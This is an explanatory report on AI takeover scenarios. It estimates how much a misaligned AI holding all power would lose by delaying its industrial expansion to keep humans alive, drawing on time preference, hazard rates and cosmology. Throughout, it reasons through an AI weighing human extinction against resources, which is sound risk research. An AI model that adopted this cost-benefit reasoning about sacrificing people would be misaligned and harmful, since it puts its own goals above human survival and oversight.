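# Time preference and the risks of delay in how a misaligned AI values early resources

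## Why would a short delay matter to an AI that could have galaxies?

Time preference is the tendency to value an outcome less the later it arrives. People often take a smaller sum today over a larger one next year, for example, and economists express the strength of this preference as a yearly discount rate. In writing about the risks of advanced AI, time preference bears on whether an AI that took power from humanity would bother to keep people alive.

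The AI in this scenario is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what its developers intended, and it holds effectively all power. It wants matter and energy to pursue those goals. The quickest way to get them is to start on Earth, with factories and power plants that build more factories and power plants. At full speed, this growth gives off enough heat and waste to make the planet unlivable, so people would die even if the AI's plans had nothing to do with them. Keeping them alive delays the AI, because it has to slow down or work around them.

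A short delay seems to matter little to an AI with spacecraft. Its final reach, meaning everything it could ever acquire given the speed of light and the expansion of the universe, is a great many galaxies. Its early resources, meaning what it can use in the first years after takeover (chiefly Earth, then the rest of the solar system), are almost nothing by comparison. Starting a few weeks late would barely reduce its final reach, so even a faint wish to spare people ought to be enough to make the AI wait, provided that it is patient and nothing goes wrong for it in the meantime.

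### How long, and how much?

Most of the published numbers come from one running argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started it with *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argued that an AI indifferent to life would burn the biosphere for fuel, and would freeze whatever was left once it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all the Sun's output. Even the biosphere's relatively small supply of energy would be worth taking, in his view, because extra energy early on lets the AI think, design or launch probes a little faster, and faster probes reach galaxies that would otherwise slip out of range.

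Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should discuss quantities. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between one billionth and one trillionth of its resources. He considered the biosphere's energy negligible and thought the Dyson sphere mattered much less than the damage rapid industry would do to the climate. He thought keeping Earth livable through that would slow the AI by "more like a month than a year". On the views he associated with MIRI, which he found implausible, the delay should be hours or days. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, far less than people spend on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

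Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He puts the slowdown at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and the loss at well under one billionth of the resources AIs will eventually have.

Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives the figure of a month. Christiano says it depends on how the burst of growth unfolds, and Greenblatt ties his to a fast takeoff, a quick advance from human-level AI to something far beyond it. The step from a month to a billionth is better supported, because it depends on how quickly galaxies recede out of range, which astronomers can measure.

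### Saving the planet, or only the people

"Keeping people alive" covers several different projects, which Greenblatt ranks by the resources they would use. Preserving Earth itself would use the most, and it means limiting the industry that would wreck the environment and growing more in space instead. He expects even this to use less than one billionth of resources. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while the oceans boil outside would use less. Uploading people, by scanning their brains and running them as software, would use the least, perhaps one trillionth. He counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

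In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt sketches how the shelter plan would go. The AI builds at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters. It then makes them and moves people in, pausing its expansion where necessary so that the environment doesn't kill people before they are inside. Afterwards it finishes the expansion. The delay lasts as long as the move. Preserving the planet would cause a longer delay, under three years and probably under one. A commenter was less sure, because starting from the Moon and then Mercury, instead of from Earth, causes delays that are harder to avoid.

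Greenblatt writes in the same thread that the main downside of uploading is the delay from gathering and scanning people before they die, which he finds comparable to the delay from sheltering them. This makes the bottom of the ranking less certain. The order of the three options seems reasonable, but the thousandfold gap between a billionth and a trillionth shouldn't carry much weight.

He also puts the loss to a patient AI from giving humanity an entire star, some decades later, at far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. Even if the initial delay loses the AI only one trillionth of those resources, the bottom of Christiano's range, that is still more than a hundred million times as much as the star (calculated here from his figure and Christiano's). A short delay matters because it accounts for nearly everything the AI would lose by sparing people, while the land and sunlight they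 need are practically negligible on this scale. If something makes time a thousand times more valuable to the AI, the loss from sparing people therefore becomes about a thousand times larger too.

Critics of the "space is big" argument usually measure the AI's loss in sunlight instead. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), calculates that a hole in the Dyson shell big enough to light Earth would deprive the AI of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault won't send it, because a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want. Christiano would probably agree, since he too thinks the crux is whether the AI cares about people a tiny amount.

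### Greenblatt's chain of guesses

An AI's motive to spare people can be measured as the largest fraction of its total value that it would give up to keep them alive. Greenblatt sees two possible sources for such a motive. The AI may have some concern for people left over from training, or someone else may reward it for sparing them. That could be aliens it meets later, or partners in "acausal trade", a proposed kind of bargain between parties who never communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

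Some critics deny that an AI that cares slightly about something would devote a share of its resources to it. One commenter under the LessWrong copy points out that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than setting aside 1% of the pantry for apples. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to give up small amounts of resources however rich it turns out to be. How much an AI loses by delaying matters only if some AIs are like that, so the dispute doesn't need to be settled here.

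Given a takeover, Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at perhaps 85%. He then allows about 20% for the possibility that a small motive exists and still doesn't save people from the industrial expansion, which leaves about 70% for a motive that exists and is enough. He has three such failures in mind:

- **The AI is effectively impatient.** A delay of a month costs it much more than one part in a million, by its own lights. (Most versions of impatience, he adds, also make a takeover less likely in the first place.)
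- **Several AIs are in an industrial race** and can't coordinate, so that any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by stopping to protect people.
- **The AI never gets round to it.** It may be irrational, make a mistake, or have little capacity for pursuing tiny goals. Human organisations, he notes, almost never do a good job on very cheap, very low priorities that have nothing to do with their other work.

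There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, amounting to more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. A motive that large would override most of these failures, so Greenblatt lowers the 20% to 15%. Multiplying 85% by 85% gives 72%, so the expansion would put people in mortal danger in about 28% of takeovers (the multiplication is this report's, not his). He lowers the figure slightly because some AIs may not want to expand fast. His final estimate is about a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

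These figures leave out people who die in the takeover itself or because the AI actively wants them dead. A tiny motive to spare people would do little to save them. Counting every cause, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

He later became somewhat more pessimistic. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, he gives about a 35% chance that an AI intrinsically cares enough about people to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on them. He gives about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive to spend that much, provided the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers it more for some other outcome. He now gives maybe a 35% chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, and maybe a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. He says much of the change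 comes from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

Greenblatt's revised view seems to imply a lower chance of a motive than the original post did. If the 35% and the 75% were independent and the conditions on trade held, the chance of at least one motive would be 84% (calculated here), about the same as the original 85%. But Greenblatt concedes in the same thread that the two are correlated, and the conditions might not hold.

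All of this is guesswork, and the people doing it say so. Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and was unhappy when the forum's editors promoted it. Christiano wrote that he hadn't thought about the question much, because the risk of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10% or 90%. Soares replied that much the same was true of him. One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that anyone knows enough to put a number on it.

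Other writers expect quite different outcomes. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks people would fight back and so are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of an industrial boom. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. His objection is strongest while people can still resist, and much weaker once the AI holds all the power.

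### Three ways for time to become expensive

Impatience is first on Greenblatt's list. Christiano also includes "high discount rates", which would make an AI unwilling to delay colonising space, among the likelier reasons for it to kill people. If an AI values time this way, the comforting arithmetic about galaxies fails, because it covers only what the AI can eventually get and leaves out when the AI gets it.

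The word "impatience" covers losses from delay that have different causes. The estimates already include one of these, lost reach. As the universe expands, galaxies pass beyond the range of any spacecraft, so each year of delay removes a small fraction of an AI's final reach. This loss applies at the same rate to every AI that wants distant resources, however patient it is.

Pure time preference is a feature of an AI's goals that makes it value a later result less merely because it is later, even if the result is certain and as large. An AI without this preference would be as content with a galaxy in a billion years as with the same galaxy tomorrow. If the preference is strong, the AI might care more about the next decade on Earth than about everything it could do afterwards.

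Even an AI with no preference about when it gets resources would hurry if it believed that each year of waiting carried some chance of ruin. The yearly probability of such an event is its hazard rate. One possible danger, raised by Soares, is that a humanity that has built one superintelligence may build another. A rival AI could also take resources the first one had left unclaimed, or the first AI's own goals could shift as it copies and modifies itself, which is known as value drift.

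An AI that dislikes waiting and an AI that fears the risks of waiting could behave identically. Effective impatience covers both, since it means behaviour that looks like a high discount rate, whatever the cause. Greenblatt remarks that several kinds of preference could have this effect without being impatience in the ordinary sense. In a related example from Christiano, an AI wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant datacenter. This AI may be perfectly patient about the galaxies, but it values its early resources far more than their share of everything it could eventually reach, because they include Earth.

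An AI that waits gives up a fraction of its total expected value through lost reach, time preference and risk. Greenblatt's figure for a month's delay is one part in a million, at least a thousand times his estimate for the material resources needed to spare people. An AI willing to give up one billionth of its value would spare people if that took only those resources, but would let them die if it also meant a month's delay. An AI willing to give up a thousandth would spare them in either case. The loss from delay therefore decides the outcome only for AIs whose motive to spare people is real but small. There may be many of these AIs. If Greenblatt's 30% for a large motive is included in his 85% for any motive at all, they account for 55% of takeovers (calculated here from his original figures).

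## How much does a perfectly patient AI lose by waiting?

An AI that has no time preference and faces no risks while it waits loses only reach. The reach-loss rate, λ, is the fraction of its final reach that it loses for each year of delay. The total fraction it loses by waiting is λ multiplied by the length of the delay in years.

### Why galaxies go out of range

The space between galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. A spacecraft bound for a distant galaxy has to cross space that keeps growing ahead of it. Past a certain distance, the gap widens too fast for even light to close it.

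Astronomers account for the expansion of space by using "comoving" distances, which are measured on a grid that stretches with space, so each galaxy stays at roughly the same point. Distances on this grid equal ordinary distances today. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now will eventually travel 16.5 billion light years across the grid and no further. The sphere within that distance holds about 20 billion galaxies, and nothing that leaves Earth now or later can affect anything outside it.

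Light that leaves a year later misses out on the light year it would have covered in that first year, so the sphere's radius shrinks by one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, which makes the proportional loss three times as big:

λ ≈ 3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

That is one part in 5.5 billion (calculated here), which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. He also gives the loss as about three galaxies a year. Three out of 20 billion is one part in 6.7 billion, which is slightly less, mostly because he rounded the number of galaxies up from 17.5 billion.

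Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and losing 1% would take 50 million years. Even at that rate, thousands of stars are lost every second.

By this report's calculations, a month's delay reduces an AI's final reach by a fraction of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or a quarter of a galaxy on average. On the same basis, Christiano's range of one trillionth to one billionth corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years, and his guess of about a month is well within it. Greenblatt's "well under one billionth" also holds for any delay of less than a year, so their arithmetic on lost reach is fine.

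Ord finds that the fraction lost by waiting is much the same for any spacecraft speed between 2% and 100% of light speed. A craft that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far, but each year of delay also takes only half a light year off its range. A craft slower than about 0.2% of light speed might never escape the Milky Way, in which case the AI would lose nothing to the expansion of the universe.

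Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. The Sun turns about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass into light each year, which is thousands of times smaller than λ (calculated here). This loss hardly matters to an AI that can extract energy from matter more efficiently than stars do. Ord gives the example of dropping matter into black holes, which releases 5.7% of its mass as light, whereas stars radiate less than 0.1% of theirs. An AI that could only collect starlight would lose more. A star like the Sun shines for around ten billion years, so missing a year of its light loses about one part in ten billion of the total, roughly the same as λ.

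### What if the expansion changes?

Ord's figures assume ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" accelerates the expansion of the universe. ΛCDM sets w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, at −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the results are roughly similar. If w is above −1/3, a craft could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which would leave the AI much less time.

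When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to trace how the universe has expanded, have since weakened the case for constant dark energy. According to *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025), DESI's second data release, combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe, departs from ΛCDM at 3.1 sigma. If ΛCDM were true, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence that dark energy is decaying as compelling. One model it tests shows a 93.8% preference for a future transition that may end with the universe collapsing. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) finds that no single dataset can settle whether the expansion is accelerating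 today.

Bamonti (2026) argues in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* that the data count against the ΛCDM expansion history. But they don't show that a changing form of energy is responsible, because a modified theory of gravity could produce the same history. The cause makes no difference to an AI deciding when to leave, because λ depends only on how space expands.

λ is also hard to push up very far. Whatever the expansion does later, a year's delay now costs light one light year of range, so λ is always three divided by the reachable radius in light years. For λ to be one part in a million, that radius would have to be three million light years, barely past the Andromeda galaxy (calculated here). The universe would have to end within a few million years. A collapse billions of years away would limit both how far the AI could get and how long it could use what it found,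 but a year would still be a tiny part of either.

### From one planet to every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that preparing to launch spacecraft at billions of galaxies could take decades, and the launch itself a few hours.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, throw the material into orbit and turn it into more solar collectors, which beam energy back for more mining. They assume that rock takes five years to become a working collector and that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material. Growth is slow at first, but each batch of collectors powers the construction of a bigger one. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. By then the collectors surround the Sun. Going from one square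 kilometre to a full shell takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average (calculated here).

Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself and whatever else is needed. A fixed launcher near the Sun accelerates the probe, so it needs fuel only for braking. In the fusion version, 15-tonne probes leave at 80% of light speed, two for each galaxy in case one hits dust. Launching all of them takes six hours of the Sun's energy output, which gives the paper its title. Launching antimatter probes at 99% of light speed would take a little over two hours of that output.

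The 30-gram replicator mass is an optimistic guess, based partly on the fact that an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. With 500-tonne replicators, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as the upper limit, the launch would take 754 to 11,400 years.

At the rate λ, the entire 31-year construction stage reduces final reach by less than six billionths (calculated here). If Armstrong and Sandberg are about right on timing, an AI could not gain more than that by speeding up construction in the solar system, however ruthlessly it acted.

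Probe speed matters far more than the starting date. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes can reach 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed and 4.13 billion at 99%. Even the higher figure is below Ord's, because these probes coast and gradually slow down, and because the paper counts only bright galaxies. A patient AI would spend centuries on a better engine. Ord makes the same point about human civilisation, saying that a year's delay would be worth it if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion.

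### How fast could industry double?

Armstrong and Sandberg's machines are hypothetical, while Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from existing industry. He takes the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, and calculates how fast the system could copy itself if it reinvested all its output. Output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction time. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

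Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so an AI much better than people at engineering ought to beat these rates. But the first few years would be slower, because there are few robots today and not enough machine tools to build them quickly. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Other economists agree at least on the direction. Trammell and Korinek find that self-replicating machines would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for the research organisation Forethought in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder shows such an explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of Binder's work as a forecast, but it matters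 less here, where the AI has already taken over and wants to build as fast as it can.

### Turning resources into days

A growth rate makes it possible to express early resources as time. Let the AI's starting base, meaning its factories, power plants and robots, grow exponentially at a rate g. If it gives up a fraction f of the base on the first day and everything else grows as before, it is always 1 − f times as big as it would have been. It therefore reaches every later size with the same delay:

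τ = −ln(1 − f) / g

With a one-year doubling time, g is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. Giving up 10% of the base sets growth back by 0.105 / 0.69 years, or about 55 days. The table gives other cases, all calculated for this report.

| Share of starting base given up | Delay if industry doubles yearly | Delay if it doubles every two years | Final reach lost (yearly doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 11 days | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |
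| 10% | 55 days | 111 days | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 50% | 1 year | 2 years | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All but a millionth | 20 years | 40 years | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

If industry doubles every year, giving up about 6% of its industrial base sets the AI back by a month. Faster growth shortens the delay from a given sacrifice, because the AI replaces what it gave up sooner. If industry doubled every month, giving up 10% of the base would delay the AI by less than five days.

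The last row shows that an AI could leave with only a millionth of its industry, hand over the rest, and still lose less than four billionths of what it could ever have.

### Where the conversion breaks down

The formula is also less reliable for that last row, because it assumes any fraction of the base can grow. A real seed needs a working set of mines, smelters, chip factories and so on, and below some size it can't reproduce at all. Which part the AI gives up matters too. In Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, each sector can produce only as much as its installed machinery allows, and the fastest-growing economy has large machinery, metals and construction sectors. Losing a tenth of the world's machine tools would slow growth much more than losing a tenth of its office buildings.

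The formula also covers only a single sacrifice, whereas people need food and power every year. If upkeep takes a fixed amount C of new capacity per year, this has exactly the same effect as giving up C/g of the base at the start (calculated here). If the base doubles every year, C/g is about 1.4 years' worth of upkeep, however long the upkeep continues. If C were as large as the base's initial growth, the base would never grow, so upkeep could be a serious problem for an AI that started out very small.

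The AI loses more if people's claim grows along with the economy. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months, about eight months slower than one reinvesting everything. Humanity's current power use is some 45 doublings short of the Sun's full output. Giving people half of all output until then would therefore delay the AI by about 30 years, and it would lose between five and six billionths of its final reach (calculated here, on the generous assumption that Binder's rates hold that long).

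Sometimes the AI's growth is limited by something other than the size of its base. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links", the slowest tasks in a chain of production, restrain the explosive growth that automation would otherwise cause. An AI waiting on slow experiments with probe engines would lose little or nothing by giving up factories it couldn't use until the experiments were done. But if sparing people interfered with the experiments themselves, the delay could be longer than the formula suggests.

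Growth within the solar system is also limited by the Sun's total output. Once the AI captures all of it, giving up a share slows the work in proportion. With a tenth less sunlight, Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch would take 40 minutes longer. The hole in the Dyson shell that Yudkowsky calculated for lighting Earth would add about ten microseconds to the launch, or just under three minutes if the launch took 11,400 years (calculated here).

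### Does burning the biosphere buy galaxies?

These numbers can be used to test Soares's claim that burning the biosphere would win the AI extra galaxies. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he recalls, without having rechecked it, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even on the generous assumption that this holds for Earth's whole surface, including the oceans, the biosphere would yield only about as much energy as the planet receives from the sun in ten days.

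This is a lot of energy early on, enough to run human civilisation at its present power use for more than 400 years (calculated here from Ord's figures). If energy were the bottleneck in the first months after takeover, burning forests could speed things up noticeably. If it saved a full year, the AI would gain about three galaxies. Soares is therefore right that galaxies are at stake, but three galaxies are less than one part in five billion of those the AI could reach.

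By the time the probes leave, the biosphere is worth almost nothing to the AI. Its energy equals less than half a millisecond of the Sun's output, so an AI that had spared it could make up the difference by collecting sunlight for that much longer. Faster probes would be valuable, but the AI could get the same increase in speed from that extra sunlight.

Anything people hold is likewise worth most to the AI at the very start. If the AI's resources double every year, letting people keep a tenth of the starting base delays it by 55 days. Ten years later, the same quantity of machines would be about one ten-thousandth of what the AI owned, and giving it up would delay the AI by about 75 minutes (calculated here). The resources are worth roughly a thousand times as much at the start as a decade later, but a patient AI values them only for the time they save, and a 55-day delay loses it about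 three parts in 100 billion of everything it could reach. Their high early value therefore need not leave people in a poor position to negotiate over land and industry.

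## How do impatience and risk raise the price of waiting?

A patient AI in no danger loses almost nothing by starting its expansion a month late, but time preference and risk can make the loss from the same delay far larger. The price of delay is everything the AI loses by waiting, as a fraction of its total expected value, and it can be calculated with a short formula.

### From a yearly rate to a price

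An AI that discounts exponentially at a yearly rate δ multiplies the value of anything it gets T years from now by e^(−δT), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1% a year, something a year away counts for 99% of its full value, something 69 years away for half, and something 500 years away for less than 1%.

Starting τ years late moves every outcome from T to T + τ, which multiplies its value by a further e^(−δτ). This factor doesn't depend on T, so a factory due next month and a galaxy due in a billion years lose the same fraction of their value, and calculating the loss doesn't require a timetable for the expansion. Only exponential discounting has this property, and an AI might discount in some other way or not at all.

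Risk leads to the same expression. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a blackbird waiting beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, at a constant hazard rate r, the chance that the berries last until time T is e^(−rT). The bird should therefore value berries worth V at e^(−rT)V, exactly as if it discounted them at the rate r, even if it doesn't care when it eats.

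Dasgupta and Maskin call this the conventional explanation of why animals and people discount, and credit it to Yaari (1965), *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Yaari's consumer decides how much to spend and save without knowing when he will die. *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky, 2011) sets out the model: the consumer adds up the satisfaction he gets from spending at each moment, discounts it for time preference, and counts only the moments when he is alive. If his yearly risk of death is a constant h, his chance of being alive at time t is e^(−ht). This chance multiplies his discount factor for time preference, so his total discount rate is his rate of time preference plus h.

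An AI's hazard rate h is the sum of the yearly chances of everything that could end or ruin its project. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds risks in the same way for people who face a yearly risk m of dying individually and a yearly risk M of dying because humanity goes extinct. The chance of dying in a given year is M + m − Mm, where the last term avoids double counting. That term becomes negligible over short periods, so a selfish person discounts at the sum of the two rates, regardless of which risk would kill him.

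That leaves reach. A delay of τ years preserves a fraction 1 − λτ of the AI's final reach, which for any delay of interest is practically e^(−λτ). Multiplying the three factors gives the fraction of its value that the AI keeps, and the rest is the price:

price of delay = 1 − e^(−(λ + δ + h)τ) ≈ (λ + δ + h) × τ

The approximation is good when the result is small. At a combined rate of 10%, a year's delay reduces the value of resources by 9.5% under the exact formula and 10% under the approximation.

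Suppose the AI has no time preference but faces a 1% chance of ruin each year, close to the risk of death for a person in their late sixties (Milevsky's example is a 65-year-old with a yearly rate of 0.81%). A month's delay then reduces the AI's total expected value by about 0.083%. The loss from the expansion of the universe, which puts resources out of reach, is about 55 million times smaller over that month. Expansion alone would take about 4.6 million years to cause a 0.083% loss (calculated here).

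Early industry becomes valuable for the same reason. If industry doubles every year, giving up a tenth of the starting base sets the AI's expansion back by 55 days. At a combined rate of 1% a year, the AI then loses 0.15% of its total value. For small sacrifices, the loss is the share of the base given up multiplied by the combined rate and divided by the growth rate. Each hundredth of the starting base is therefore worth about 0.014% of the total (calculated here), even though a few factories and power plants would be a tiny part of what the AI will eventually own.

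### How much impatience can a small motive outweigh?

An AI will accept a delay if its motive to spare people is at least as large as what it would lose by waiting. For a month's delay, the highest combined annual rate it can tolerate is therefore about twelve times its motive. The table also expresses each rate as a risk and shows how long the AI would wait if its combined rate were 1% a year. The figures are this report's own calculations and leave out the material resources that people need.

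| Motive to spare | Highest yearly rate at which it accepts a month | The same rate as a risk of ruin | Longest delay it accepts at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1.2% | Once in 83 years | 37 days |
| One millionth | 0.0012% | Once in 83,000 years | 53 minutes |
| One billionth | 0.0000012% | Once in 83 million years | 3 seconds |
| One trillionth | None | None | 3 milliseconds |

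An AI with a motive of one trillionth would refuse to wait a month even if it were perfectly patient and faced no risk. Its limit would be 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, about one-fifteenth of λ, so lost reach alone is enough to make it refuse. It would wait about two days.

The second row matches an exception in the estimate by Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who calls an AI "effectively impatient" if a month's delay loses it much more than one millionth of the value at stake. A loss of one millionth a month corresponds to a discount rate of just over a thousandth of a percent a year. An AI with this rate would give half weight to an outcome nearly 58,000 years away (calculated here). It would be extremely patient by human standards, but a motive of one millionth would still be too weak to justify a two-month delay.

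The comforting arithmetic about galaxies therefore applies only to an AI that is patient in a very strict sense. An AI that cares about people at the level of a thousandth can tolerate roughly the dangers of human old age, but one that cares at the level of a billionth must be both nearly indifferent to time and safer than anything people have ever built. The estimates that put the resources needed to spare people at a billionth or less are for this second case.

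A larger universe wouldn't reduce the fraction of its total value that the AI loses by waiting. Doubling the number of galaxies doubles both what it stands to gain and what it loses through delay. The vastness of space is usually given as a reason for the AI to be generous, since it makes Earth's material a smaller part of the total. But the risk the AI faces during a month's delay is the same however large the universe is.

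### A discount rate shrinks the universe

So far, the calculation of the price of waiting has lumped together everything the AI could have. Discounting also makes distant stars count for less than nearer ones, because they take longer to reach.

Ord puts the number of stars within reach at between 10²¹ and 10²³. To an AI with no time preference, the Sun is therefore about one part in 10²¹ of the total, or less. Now let the AI discount at a rate δ, and let its probes leave in every direction at close to the speed of light. After T years they have reached every star within T light years. During the next year they cross a shell with an area of 4πT² square light years, which contains 4πnT² stars if there are n stars in each cubic light year. Weighting each year's stars by e^(−δT) and adding up all the years gives

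discounted number of stars = 8πn / δ³

These calculations assume that n, the density of stars around the Sun, is about 0.004 per cubic light year. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the whole reachable universe is worth about as much to the AI as 100,000 stars it could have immediately. At 10% a year, it is worth about as much as 100. The Sun's share of the total value is one part in 10²¹ without discounting, one in 100,000 at 1%, and one in 100 at 10%. Half of the discounted value lies within about 270 light years at 1% and within about 27 at 10%.

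The number of stars falls with the cube of the rate, so multiplying the rate by ten divides the number of stars by a thousand. This is because, at ten times the rate, the stars that count for much lie within a tenth of the distance, and a sphere a tenth as wide has a thousandth of the volume.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- Probes travel at nearly the speed of light. At a fraction f of that speed, the number of stars falls by a factor of f³. At 80% of light speed, the 100,000 stars become about 51,000, and at 10% they become 100.
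- They leave at once, and stars are useful on arrival. If probes leave only after the 31 years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for enclosing the Sun, and every other star then takes as long to develop, the other stars come into use at least 31 years after the Sun does. At 10% a year this reduces the hundred stars to about four.
- Stars are spread evenly. This is reasonable for a few hundred light years, but a much larger sphere sticks out of the disc of the Milky Way into space with fewer stars. For rates well below 1%, the formula therefore counts too many.
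- Every star is worth the same. Ord gives the average star half the mass of the Sun, so counting by mass would roughly double the Sun's share. It makes no difference whether a star yields its value in one go or as a constant stream that starts on arrival, because the stream multiplies every star's value by the same factor.

Another assumption is that the AI keeps reaching new stars indefinitely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objects to models in which value keeps growing in a similar way, arguing that a civilisation seeking resources would expand extremely fast and then have nowhere else to go, so its value should level off. This is a good objection to models of the very long run, but it hardly matters at a discount rate of 1%, because stars reached after the first thousand years contribute less than 0.3% of the total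 (calculated here).

The more an AI discounts the future, the larger the share of its total value it loses by giving up nearby resources, as well as by waiting. A patient AI would lose almost nothing by leaving people the entire Sun. At 1% a year, it would lose one part in 100,000, much less than the 0.083% it loses by waiting a month. The two losses are equal at a rate of about 9%, and above that, giving up the Sun is the larger loss. But people don't need the whole Sun. Yudkowsky puts the sunlight that falls on Earth at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so even at 10% a year, the AI would lose only a few trillionths of its total value by leaving Earth its light (calculated here).

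For moderately impatient AIs, Earth is still valuable mainly because expansion starts there. This changes only at extreme discount rates. If industry doubles every year, it grows at a continuous rate of 69%, so any AI with a lower discount rate gains more by investing a resource than by using it now. An AI with a higher rate would rather use Earth up immediately than build anything from it.

### Why a danger is not quite a preference

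Hazard is exactly equivalent to discounting in the blackbird's case, because the crows take everything and are always equally likely to come. Real dangers may take only part of the payoff, or become more or less likely over time. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) discusses a school of thought, going back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, in which the only good reason to discount benefits to future generations is that some calamity might prevent them. The paper compares this risk with credit risk, the risk that a borrower won't repay, and treats it as separate from time preference. It therefore recommends including the risk in the description of the payoff.

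A lender charges a shaky company extra interest because of the risk of default, not out of impatience, and will stop if the company recovers. An AI in danger likewise has a reason to prefer early resources even if it isn't impatient, and that reason weakens if the danger falls. Its hazard rate can change with what it does and when, whereas a time preference is part of its goals and doesn't depend on its circumstances.

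The table compares four AIs that each have a rate of 1% a year for a different reason. It assumes that 10²¹ stars are within reach and uses the same simplified expansion as before (calculated here).

| Why the rate is 1% a year | Price of a month's delay | The Sun's share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| The AI prefers sooner to later | 0.083% | One in 100,000 |
| Total ruin is possible for ever | 0.083% | One in 100,000 |
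| Ruin is possible until a century after the expansion begins | 0.083% | One in 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Ruin is possible until a fixed date a century from now | 0.0000000015% | One in 4 × 10²⁰ |

In the third row, the AI is safe once it has spread widely enough. A month's delay still reduces expected value by 0.083%, because it adds a month to the dangerous period. But the AI has a 37% chance of surviving the century, and if it does, it can keep everything it reaches afterwards. The galaxies therefore count for more than a third of their full value, and the Sun is again a negligible part of the total. This AI would object to a month's delay as much as an impatient one would, but it would mind leaving people a star far less.

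Ord gives a reason to expect danger to fall as an AI spreads. He argues that a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars would be much more robust, just as a species outlives its individual members. The second row applies only if the danger kept threatening all the settlements at once, however far apart they were. If each settlement had its own separate 1% risk and its neighbours could resettle it, the AI would lose far less.

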